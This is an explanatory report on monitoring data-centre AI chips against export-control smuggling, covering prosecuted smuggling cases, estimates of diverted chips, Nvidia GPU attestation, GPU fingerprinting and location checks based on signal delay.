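# Monitoring AI chips over the internet: location, use and the security risks of connection

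## Why governments want to know where AI chips are

An AI chip is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of processor first developed for video-game graphics. Google's tensor processing units are another kind, and the term "accelerator" covers both. Nvidia, an American company, sells the most AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Its data-centre models include the older A100, the H100 and H200, and the much more powerful B200 and B300.

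US rules restrict the export of the most powerful AI chips to China, but many have gone there anyway. Monitoring chips over the internet is one proposed remedy. In the leading version, a server at a known location sends a message to a chip after it has been sold, and the chip proves its identity in its reply. The time the reply takes sets an upper limit on how far the chip can be from the server. Some proposals also collect reports of what the chip is doing.

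### How the seller loses sight of a chip

Nvidia mostly does not sell its chips directly to the data centres that run them. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate in December 2026 that the company sells chips to computer makers, which assemble them with other companies' parts into servers and sell those to data centres or cloud providers. Sales often also go through distributors and resellers. A cloud company may own the server while someone in another country rents it by the hour.

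Each seller in this chain knows its own buyer but has only paperwork about the buyer after that. Huang said the smuggling was among "our customers' customers' customer", according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026). Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the responsible government agency had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

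The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls. Commerce began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022 and widened the rule a year later. In April 2025 it added the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the earlier limits. It lifted that restriction in July, and the administration later allowed sales of the H200 too, so the legality of a shipment can depend on its date. The licence requirement also covers reexport, so a firm in Malaysia needs permission to send a controlled chip on to China. Diversion is moving a chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow, and smuggling is deliberate diversion.

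### What prosecutors have proved and what they allege

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against four US residents (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). Prosecutors allege the four bought GPUs through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a real estate deal, and exported 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

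The December 2025 case is better established because a defendant admitted it. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others exported or tried to export $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors valued the chips that reached China at about $50 million, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Two other men face charges in the same investigation. Workers for one of them allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs with the name of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN".

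The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises a March 2026 indictment in a much larger case than either of these. The department does not name the US server maker involved, but most observers take it to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the firm, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker used a Southeast Asian company as the buyer on paper. They say that company ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics firm repacked machines in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

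The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy the server maker's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and a helper using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026; the manager was still a fugitive. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it does not prove the case against the other two or establish how many of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China.

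Nvidia long disputed that there was a problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted back to the company in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). On 3 December 2026 he told that committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. His admission is more credible because it runs against Nvidia's interest, but he did not estimate the scale of the smuggling.

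### How many chips

Court cases show only the smuggling schemes that were caught, so the total number of smuggled chips has to be estimated. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave the first widely used estimate. It puts the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS researchers simulated two routes: shell companies that buy modest lots from resellers, and real cloud companies that serve as fronts, buy in bulk and reexport a portion. Hao Global fits the first description, and the buyer in the Supermicro indictment worked at the scale of the second. As a rough check, the researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000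 H100s, though the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same quantity in two ways. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100, so 400 older A100s count as 126 H100-equivalents.

- On the diversion side, the researchers add up publicly alleged cases, discount them for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never arrived, and divide by the share of smuggling they think comes to light. That gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025.
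- On the resale side, they multiply the number of dealers in China by the volume each one moves, then scale up for buyers who bypass dealers. That gives about 700,000.

The blended estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that the median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. It would be closer to a quarter of the 2.8 million given in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a total that includes capacity Chinese firms use remotely through the cloud.

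Most of the spread in this estimate comes from the detection rate, which is close to a guess. Epoch AI's researchers use a median of 25 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 percent (a note to the same report gives 10 to 60). Each chip in a known case represents ten chips in total if the rate is 10 percent, but only 1.25 if it is 80 percent.

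Two cases also make up nine-tenths of the known total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. One is the Supermicro case, where the indictment explicitly places only about a fifth of the servers, by value, in China. The other is a shortfall of some 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. Epoch AI's model accounts for the uncertainty in both cases, including the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

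The rough agreement among published estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they are not independent. The resale half of Epoch AI's model borrows heavily from CNAS, and a separate ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents starts from the CNAS figure for 2024. Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China and an importer there has less to hide than the exporter, but mismatches in customs data can also have more ordinary causes.

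Nvidia counters that data centres are "massive and complex systems, making any smuggling extremely difficult and risky", as a company spokesman said in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Nvidia also does not support or repair restricted products. These obstacles may well deter someone who wants to build a giant cluster from smuggled chips, but the argument is less persuasive for the trade that reporters found in China, where one dealer described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time.

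Significant smuggling is therefore very likely, though its size is uncertain by a factor of about five. CNAS considers that uncertainty itself a reason for monitoring, because if owners abroad had to prove regularly that their chips were not in China, BIS would learn which chips had gone missing and which exporter had handled them.

### Which chip, where, and doing what

A monitor can ask three things about a chip, and each needs its own evidence.

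The first step is to identify the chip, and the dummy servers show why. Stickers can be removed with a hair dryer and put on another machine, so reading them doesn't prove which chips are present. A cryptographic reply from the chip itself is much harder to transfer to another machine.

Smuggling can put a genuine chip in the wrong country. Location verification means checking a chip's claimed location against evidence that its holder cannot easily fake.

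Governments also want to know what a chip is doing and for whom. A genuine chip can stay in the country named on its export papers and still work for someone the US government would rather not serve. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains about Chinese developers who remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such rental is generally legal at present, subject to limits on end use and to sanctions lists. A location check would not reveal it. Finding out what a chip is doing requires telemetry (automatic reports of a machine's state) or some other view of the work itself, which demands far more of the chip's holder than a location check does.

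Governments want to know where AI chips are mainly because of smuggling, but they have other reasons. A chip registry would list each controlled chip with its owner and declared location. CNAS proposed something similar when it suggested that companies notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership. Periodic checks could then compare the entries with the actual chips. A registry would also show where large clusters are forming, which matters to a government concerned about who can train the most capable models, even if no one has broken an export rule. States that agreed to limit such training would need a way to count each other's chips, and probably some evidence of what the chips were computing. All of these uses would miss chips that were never registered, such as those a country makes for itself.

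### Who wants what

The *holder* is whoever has the chip, usually a cloud company or a data-centre operator. An honest holder wants its machines to run without interruption and its customers' work to stay private. It may still welcome a cheap way to prove its honesty, especially in a country that the US government regards as a smuggling risk.

The *chipmaker* wants to sell chips. Nvidia has resisted endorsing the Chip Security Act, the US bill that would require location verification, and fears that foreign customers will distrust a chip that sends data back, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Many duties under the export rules depend on what a seller knew, so knowing less can seem safer, but BIS can treat ignoring warning signs as an aggravating factor. Nvidia has since built Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre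 GPUs that Huang presented to the Senate as a tool against smuggling.

The regulator, BIS, wants leads it can act on because it cannot inspect everything. CNAS estimated the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases at $140 million, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

Smugglers are motivated by profit. One broker handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. Penalties have not always been heavy. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). Smugglers also have physical possession of the chips and can take as long as they like to tamper with them.

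*Outside attackers*, who may be criminals or foreign intelligence services, may not care where the chip is. They want to get access to the AI models and customer data on the machine, or to disrupt it, and a monitoring channel could give them another way in.

These roles overlap in practice. In the Supermicro indictment, the buyer was an ordinary holder on paper, and one of the alleged smugglers sat on the server maker's board. Monitors who relied on the word of either would not have learned about the alleged smuggling from them.

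### Connections, firewalls and signatures

A *network connection* is a path along which two computers exchange messages. Software splits each message into small packets labelled with the destination's address, and machines called routers relay the packets to it. An AI chip normally has no internet address of its own. Its host server has one, and software on that server carries messages to and from the chip, so everything that passes between the chip and a monitor goes through equipment the chip's holder controls.

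A *firewall* is a filter between a private network and the outside. Its operator sets rules for which messages may pass, based on their address, type and direction. A common rule lets machines inside the network open connections to the outside but blocks connections opened from outside. For a monitor to reach a chip behind such a firewall, either the chip's host server must contact the monitor first, or the operator must change the rules to let the monitor's messages in.

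A *cryptographic signature* is a number that a device computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits the message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature in any realistic amount of time. A valid signature shows only that something with access to the secret key signed that exact message, so its value as proof of a chip's identity depends on whether the key can ever leave the chip. The signature does not hide the message or show where the signer was.

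## Proving which chip is answering

Serial-number stickers are easy to swap, so a monitor needs proof of identity from the chip itself. The usual technique is remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed proof of its identity and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, described the general process in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An attester (here the GPU) produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks it, and a relying party acts on the result. For export controls, the relying party might be BIS or a chipmaker that has to report to BIS.

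Nvidia built its attestation system for confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware hides a customer's data and code from the company that runs the server. The customer checks the GPU before sending it anything secret. Although the system wasn't designed for export controls, its designers assumed that whoever runs the server might be dishonest, and anyone monitoring chips must assume this too.

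### From a factory key to a pass or fail

Nvidia burns a different secret device key into fuses on each GPU during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host server. The GPU also carries a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

Most of what happens next is proprietary. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced it together for the H100 from Nvidia's documents and patents, and from experiments with part of the driver (the software through which a server controls its GPU). When the GPU starts, code that no one can change after manufacture loads the next layer of firmware and authenticates it. The GPU then derives a further key pair, the attestation key, from measurements it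 takes during startup. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. A check goes as follows:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. They link the attestation key to the device key, and the device key to a root certificate that Nvidia signed itself. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
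2. The verifier sends a random number, known as a challenge or nonce.
3. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce and 64 measurement records. Each record holds a hash of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A hash is a short digest of data, and any change to the data produces a different one.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, and looks up the hashes that Nvidia expects for those versions.
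5. If every measurement matches an expected value, the GPU passes. A single mismatch means a fail.

Nvidia's Attestation SDK, a software kit whose version 1.0 was released in January 2026, runs on the host server and collects the evidence. The Remote Attestation Service, in Nvidia's cloud, compares that evidence with the expected hashes. These hashes come from Reference Integrity Manifests, signed files that Nvidia generates whenever it builds a new version of the driver or of the firmware the GPU boots from. The service also signs its result, so BIS could check a result forwarded by a data-centre operator without having to trust the operator.

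BIS would still have to trust Nvidia, which supplies the device key, the reference values and the list of revoked certificates, and usually decides whether the chip passes. Intel runs its own attestation service that also handles Nvidia GPUs, and it can compare the evidence with the reference values locally instead of sending the evidence to Nvidia's cloud. Even then, the reference values and revocation status come from Nvidia, according to Intel (2026).

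A GPU can fail attestation without having been tampered with. Nvidia's diagnostics permanently switch off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H200), which changes the hardware the GPU measures. With certain driver versions, such a GPU can fail attestation even though it works normally, and Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability. Intel also warns that it issues no result if Nvidia's service is down.

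### Why the challenge must be fresh

Suppose the verifier asked for a signed report without sending a random number. A holder in Malaysia could save one valid report, ship the GPU to China and leave a cheap computer behind to send the saved report at every check. The signature would be valid each time because nobody had altered the report. For years, the GPU would still appear to be working in Malaysia.

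The nonce prevents this because an old report contains an old number. The IETF's draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) explains that when the signed evidence includes the nonce, the verifier knows the device produced it for the current check. The number also has to be unpredictable, because a holder who could guess next year's challenges could have the GPU sign replies to them before it left the country. Intel's software uses a 32-byte nonce, which has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, far too many for anyone to collect replies in advance.

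### Why the host's processor only relays

According to the proposal *Location Verification for AI Chips*, most GPUs cannot run the verification protocol on their own, so the server's ordinary processor, the CPU, has to run it for them. In Nvidia's system, the driver on the host server requests the GPU's evidence and passes it on.

The holder controls that CPU and can use it to delay or drop messages, but can't change a signed report without breaking the signature. This protection disappears if the CPU can read the signing key, because the holder can then copy the key to any computer. A cheap server in Kuala Lumpur could sign reports for a GPU in Shenzhen, with a fresh nonce every time. *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore calls for a CPU that can't copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely, and that only passes on messages the GPU has signed.

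Remote use is harder to rule out than copying. The server in Kuala Lumpur doesn't need the key if it can forward each challenge to the GPU in Shenzhen and send back the genuine signed reply. Every step of the attestation would succeed. Location schemes time the reply because this detour adds delay. According to the proposal, the design of some newer products also limits how far apart the CPU and GPU can be.

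### Which chips can attest

Support depends on the generation of the chip and on whether the operator has turned on confidential computing.

| Generation | Examples | Attestation in confidential-computing mode | Attestation outside that mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | No | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin systems | Yes | Yes |

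Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with Hopper. In that mode, a single Blackwell GPU goes through the same attestation steps as a Hopper GPU, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Outside that mode, Nvidia's library for collecting evidence supports Blackwell, and Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide for Fleet Intelligence limits attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs. Fleet Intelligence still monitors Hopper GPUs, but without attestation.

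These limits matter because the smuggling cases involve many older chips. The 400 A100s in the Janford Realtor case predate the attestation system. The H100s and H200s that Hao Global handled could attest only in confidential-computing mode. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains that this mode also needs a CPU with matching security features. A rule requiring attestation from Hopper GPUs would therefore force many honest operators to change how they run their servers. The mode also reduces speed somewhat. In Nvidia's own benchmark, which ran one language model on B300s, throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 percent.

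Software could close part of this gap. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the company was examining options for Hopper and Ampere, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. But Nvidia can't add hardware to chips it has already sold, and the official said that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere.

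### If the key leaves the chip

All of this assumes that the device key stays inside the GPU. If someone extracted it, a decoy in a permitted country would pass every identity check while the real chip ran elsewhere.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential computing is meant to withstand software attacks and basic physical ones, but they list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. That limit is reasonable for cloud customers, since few cloud companies would take apart an expensive GPU to read one customer's data, but smugglers have more time and more to gain. Physical attacks have already cast doubt on the security of confidential-computing hardware, and Tee and Happel (2026) argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone who has a GPU might be able to extract its key.

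How much this helps a smuggler depends on the cost per chip. Each GPU has its own key, so an order like the 2,400 H100s mentioned earlier would take 2,400 extractions, and each would have to leave the chip working for the buyer. Nvidia could also revoke the certificate of any GPU it knew to be compromised, though it would have no reason to investigate if the decoy were good. The device key is probably still a serious but not absolute obstacle to smuggling in bulk.

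### Recognising a chip without a key

Two GPUs of the same model are never quite identical, because manufacturing leaves small physical differences. In *DRAWNAPART* (2022), Laor and colleagues used tiny variations in the speed of the processing units to tell GPUs of the same model apart, in order to track web browsers. Tee and Happel apply the idea to export controls. The chipmaker would run a test program on each GPU before sale and record the result as a fingerprint. Later, a trusted server would have the GPU run the program again and compare the new result with the fingerprint.

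Their program makes the GPU's parallel processing blocks race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the blocks reach the counter differs from GPU to GPU and forms the fingerprint. A single fixed fingerprint would bring back the replay problem, since the holder could save it and ship the chip elsewhere. The program therefore takes a random seed that changes the race and so the fingerprint. The chipmaker has to record the answers for every seed in advance, whereas a signing key can be used to answer any challenge.

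Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs and ran the program on each GPU ten times per seed, using two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the GPU's record and treated the other two as later checks, which they matched to the closest record. Matching a single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised that to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

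This is a good result for a proof of concept, but it covers only 24 GPUs. A registry might hold hundreds of thousands, which would make it more likely that two chips look alike. A monitor would usually know which chip it expected, so it would only need to confirm a claimed identity, which is easier than searching the whole registry. It would still have to decide how close a match must be, and runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot. Tee and Happel expect that a larger system would need more fingerprints per chip.

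They also have yet to show that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, offer a little evidence from another kind of fingerprint, a map of how long each processing block takes to read memory. On one GPU under full load for six hours, the map hardly changed (its correlation with the first measurement never fell below 0.9997). But they tested identification on two GPUs of different models, and acknowledge that this does not show whether the map can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They regard key-based attestation as the stronger method where the hardware offers it. The fingerprint in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in arithmetic to identify only the model, so it would miss a swap of one H100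 for another.

Nobody has yet shown that these fingerprints can withstand a determined adversary. A holder who could simulate a GPU accurately and quickly enough would no longer need the GPU to answer. A holder could also speed up the test program and use the time saved to hide a longer journey for the messages. Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds, so running it one percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel roughly 2,900 kilometres and back. They suggest developing many different programs, so that a holder who had beaten the known ones could not be sure of beating the next. Fingerprinting would not help much with chips already sold, since someone would first have to record their fingerprints under supervision.

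### What a pass establishes

Intel's documentation includes a sample attestation result for two Blackwell GPUs. For each GPU, it lists the hardware model, a unique device number, the driver and firmware versions, and the outcome of each check, including those on the nonce, signature and certificates. It does not list the GPU's country, owner or workload. This matches Nvidia's description of attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware.

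A monitor benefits from checking the firmware because altered firmware could falsify later reports of what the chip is doing. But a GPU with authentic firmware can train any model for any customer, and it will pass attestation whether it is in Singapore or Shenzhen. Nvidia collects the internet address from which a request reaches its attestation service, but a holder can route the request through a server in another country, so a monitor that wants to locate the chip has to time the chip's reply.

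## Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

Timing a device's reply is one of the least precise ways to locate it. A timed reply might only place a chip within a few hundred kilometres, while GPS can place a phone within a few metres. Proposals for monitoring AI chips still favour timing because GPS was designed for people who want to know their own location, not for tracking chips held by smugglers who want the result to be wrong.

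### GPS, radio beacons and network addresses

Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the options in their 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The table mostly follows their comparison. The precision given for network addresses is only a rule of thumb. The later proposal cited in the previous section has the same title and builds on their report.

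| Method | Typical precision | Extra hardware | How a holder could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3–100 m | Receiver with a clear view of the sky | Broadcast false satellite signals |
| Mobile masts and Wi-Fi | 50–500 m in most cities | Antenna | Imitate the transmitters |
| Network-address lookup | Usually the country, sometimes the city | None | Send traffic through a server elsewhere |
| Signal delay | 10–1,000 km | Probably none on the chip, but trusted servers elsewhere | Use a faster connection than the monitor allowed for |

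A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. Ordinary civilian signals carry no proof of their origin, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate them. Researchers demonstrated this at a cost of about $200, and another team used false signals to steer a yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. GPS signals also often can't get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers.

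Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast signals that a receiver can authenticate. The later proposal suggests using these signals alongside timing at data centres close to a restricted country. The operator of the data centre would have to install an antenna. Authentication would make the signals harder to forge, but a chip's holder might still record and rebroadcast them. The reading also shows only where the antenna is, and the chip could be somewhere else.

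Looking up a chip's network address is the easiest method, because databases already list where blocks of internet addresses are in use. A holder can defeat the lookup by routing traffic through another country, so it is only a cross-check that would catch a careless smuggler.

Delay is harder to fake because no one can make a signal travel faster than light.

### The distance bound

Suppose a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends a random number to a chip and receives a signed reply after a round-trip time *T*. The chip can't sign the number before it arrives, so one message must have travelled to the chip and another back, each covering at least the straight-line distance, *d*, between server and chip.

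If the chip needs at least a time *p* to prepare its reply, the messages spent at most *T* − *p* travelling. At a signal speed *v*, they covered at most *v* × (*T* − *p*) there and back, so

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) ÷ 2

The two messages may take different or indirect routes, but neither route can be shorter than *d*, so the bound still holds. The calculation needs only the landmark's clock, so the monitor doesn't have to trust a clock in the holder's possession, as it would if the chip had to report when the message arrived.

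Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds about 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance, or 150 kilometres if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

Only the vacuum figure gives a strict bound. The fibre figure depends on an assumption about the holder's equipment, and the holder could beat it by sending the messages part of the way by microwave or by laser link through satellites. Brass and Aarne consider this possible but difficult, because switching between fibre and radio or laser adds delay. Subtracting a processing time *p* that the holder can beat also makes the bound false, but subtracting nothing is always safe.

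Brass and Aarne applied the speed of light in a vacuum to real ping times (a ping is a short message sent to get an immediate reply). They estimated that such a strict check would often fail to clear chips that were where they should be, perhaps more than half the time. Real connections are slower than straight fibre, and using the vacuum speed adds another 50 percent to every calculated distance.

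### Singapore, Malaysia and southern China

For example, a chip's export papers might place it in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. A landmark in Singapore sends the chip a request and gets a signed reply in 3 milliseconds. If nothing is subtracted for processing, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the landmark at the speed of light in fibre, and within 450 kilometres at the strict limit, the speed of light in a vacuum.

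The nearest part of China to Singapore, apart from China's outposts in the South China Sea, is the south coast of the island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen, on the mainland, is about 2,600 kilometres away.

| Place | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply, fibre | Fastest possible reply, vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Southern Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13.3 ms |
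| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17.3 ms |

A chip in Hainan could not reply in under 13.3 milliseconds whatever equipment its holder had, so the 3-millisecond reply rules out Hainan and everywhere further north in China. A 10-millisecond reply would also rule them out, so the test can work even over a mediocre connection. A 15-millisecond reply would rule out Hainan only if the signal travelled by ordinary fibre.

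Based on the reply, the chip could equally be in Malaysia, in Singapore or on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. This uncertainty matters little if the aim is to catch diversion to China, but it would matter for a registry that had to confirm which country each chip was in.

### How slow signing loosens the bound

The example left out the time the chip takes to sign. Suppose signing takes 40 milliseconds, and the honest chip in Johor therefore replies after 43 milliseconds. If the monitor doesn't subtract the signing time, the strict bound becomes 6,450 kilometres, and a circle of that radius around Singapore covers all of China.

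The monitor could subtract the signing time. If tests showed that a signature always took at least 39 milliseconds, 4 milliseconds would be left for travel and the strict bound would shrink to 600 kilometres. But this bound would hold only if the holder couldn't speed up the chip. If the holder cut the signing time to 20 milliseconds, a chip in Hainan could reply over a perfectly straight fibre in 40 milliseconds. The monitor would subtract 39, attribute the remaining 1 millisecond to travel and wrongly place the chip within 150 kilometres of Singapore.

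A slow signing step would therefore do little harm if its duration were perfectly predictable, but each millisecond the holder can cut from it could hide 100 to 150 kilometres of distance. The forum post *AI Compute Governance* guesses that a signature takes either less than a millisecond or a constant time. It suggests measuring the network delay separately with ordinary pings, which need no signature, and subtracting it from the delay of a signed reply to find the signing time. Ordinary pings only time the host server, however, so they cannot replace the signed exchange.

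Signing also takes much less time than a full attestation, which includes much more than the signature. The *Confidential compute attestation guide* from the cloud company io.net gives 45 to 60 seconds for a first attestation on a GPU and 30 to 45 seconds for later ones. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so under the strict bound a reply that takes longer than 133 milliseconds does not rule out any location. A location check would therefore have to time a short signed exchange and leave the rest of the attestation for before or after.

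The GPU fingerprints described in the previous section have the same weakness. Tee and Happel add that a holder could also hide extra travel time in any natural variation in their program's run time.

### What a slow reply means

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly. Messages queue behind other traffic, servers are sometimes busy, and internet routes depend more on commercial agreements between network companies than on distance. Brass and Aarne describe how a message from Moscow to a website in New York might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. It would travel about 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500.

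In one set of figures, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took an average of 356 milliseconds, while one between Seoul and Bratislava took 349, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. An estimate based on delay alone would therefore place the two cities at about the same distance from Seoul.

The holder can also delay a reply on purpose, which enlarges the circle of possible locations until it includes the chip's claimed location and many other places. Timing is therefore better at confirming that a chip is somewhere permitted than at proving that it has gone somewhere forbidden. Brass and Aarne suggest setting a hard limit in milliseconds. If a reply takes longer, the monitor treats the chip as not cleared and investigates further.

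### From one reply to a region

A single landmark works well for Johor because Singapore is nearby and China is far away. A worldwide system would need many landmarks, rules for interpreting ordinary internet delays, and a way to combine the results.

Landmarks can be sparse where the nearest restricted country is far away. Brass and Aarne think several landmarks would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, a landmark might cover only one large city or a small region. They estimate that the whole world would need several dozen at most.

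A chip's location is hardest to verify near a border. Gdansk, in Poland, is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Under the strict bound, a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in less than 0.7 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad, which leaves almost no time for signing or for the delays that ordinary network equipment adds.

A landmark's internet connection matters as well as its position. The later proposal recommends data centres with direct links to the internet providers that chip owners use. In some countries, providers send even domestic traffic abroad and back, so a landmark in the same city as the chip can get a slow reply. The proposal also recommends renting landmarks from cloud companies to save money, but warns against data centres whose private networks add delay, so the cheapest servers might not be good enough.

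Real connections are slower than straight fibre, so the fibre bound usually allows much too great a distance. Landmarks can be used to measure the excess by pinging one another, because the distances between them are already known. In *BFT-PoLoc*, Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) plotted such measurements and drew a curve along the outer edge, giving the greatest distance seen for each delay. In one example, servers that replied in 30 milliseconds were between about 400 and 1,500 kilometres away, whereas the fibre bound would have allowed 3,000.

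Calibrating in this way can halve the size of the circle, but the limit no longer follows from physics alone. It is based on how far messages have been observed to travel over ordinary connections in a given time, and a holder with an unusually direct connection could exceed it. The later proposal goes further than Sheng and colleagues and draws the curve so that about 95 percent of the measurements fall below it, which leaves about 5 percent of pairs further apart than the curve allows. If these errors were independent, a check with ten landmarks would have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one circle that excludes the chip's true location.

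**Pinging the chip.** The data-centre operator must first allow traffic between the chip's server and the landmarks through its firewall. The server then opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, which passes the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of the chip's claimed location. Each landmark sends a series of pings, typically 20, and keeps the shortest round-trip time.

Keeping the shortest delay is sound because congestion and detours can only add time. Each of the 20 replies gives a valid upper bound on the distance, and the fastest gives the tightest bound. An average would include delays unrelated to distance.

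**Combining the results.** Each landmark's shortest reply time sets the radius of a circle around it. If all the circles are right, the chip is somewhere in the area where they overlap. Sheng and colleagues define the uncertainty of the result as the distance from the claimed location to the furthest point of that area. An uncertainty of 200 kilometres means the chip could be at most 200 kilometres from where its holder says it is.

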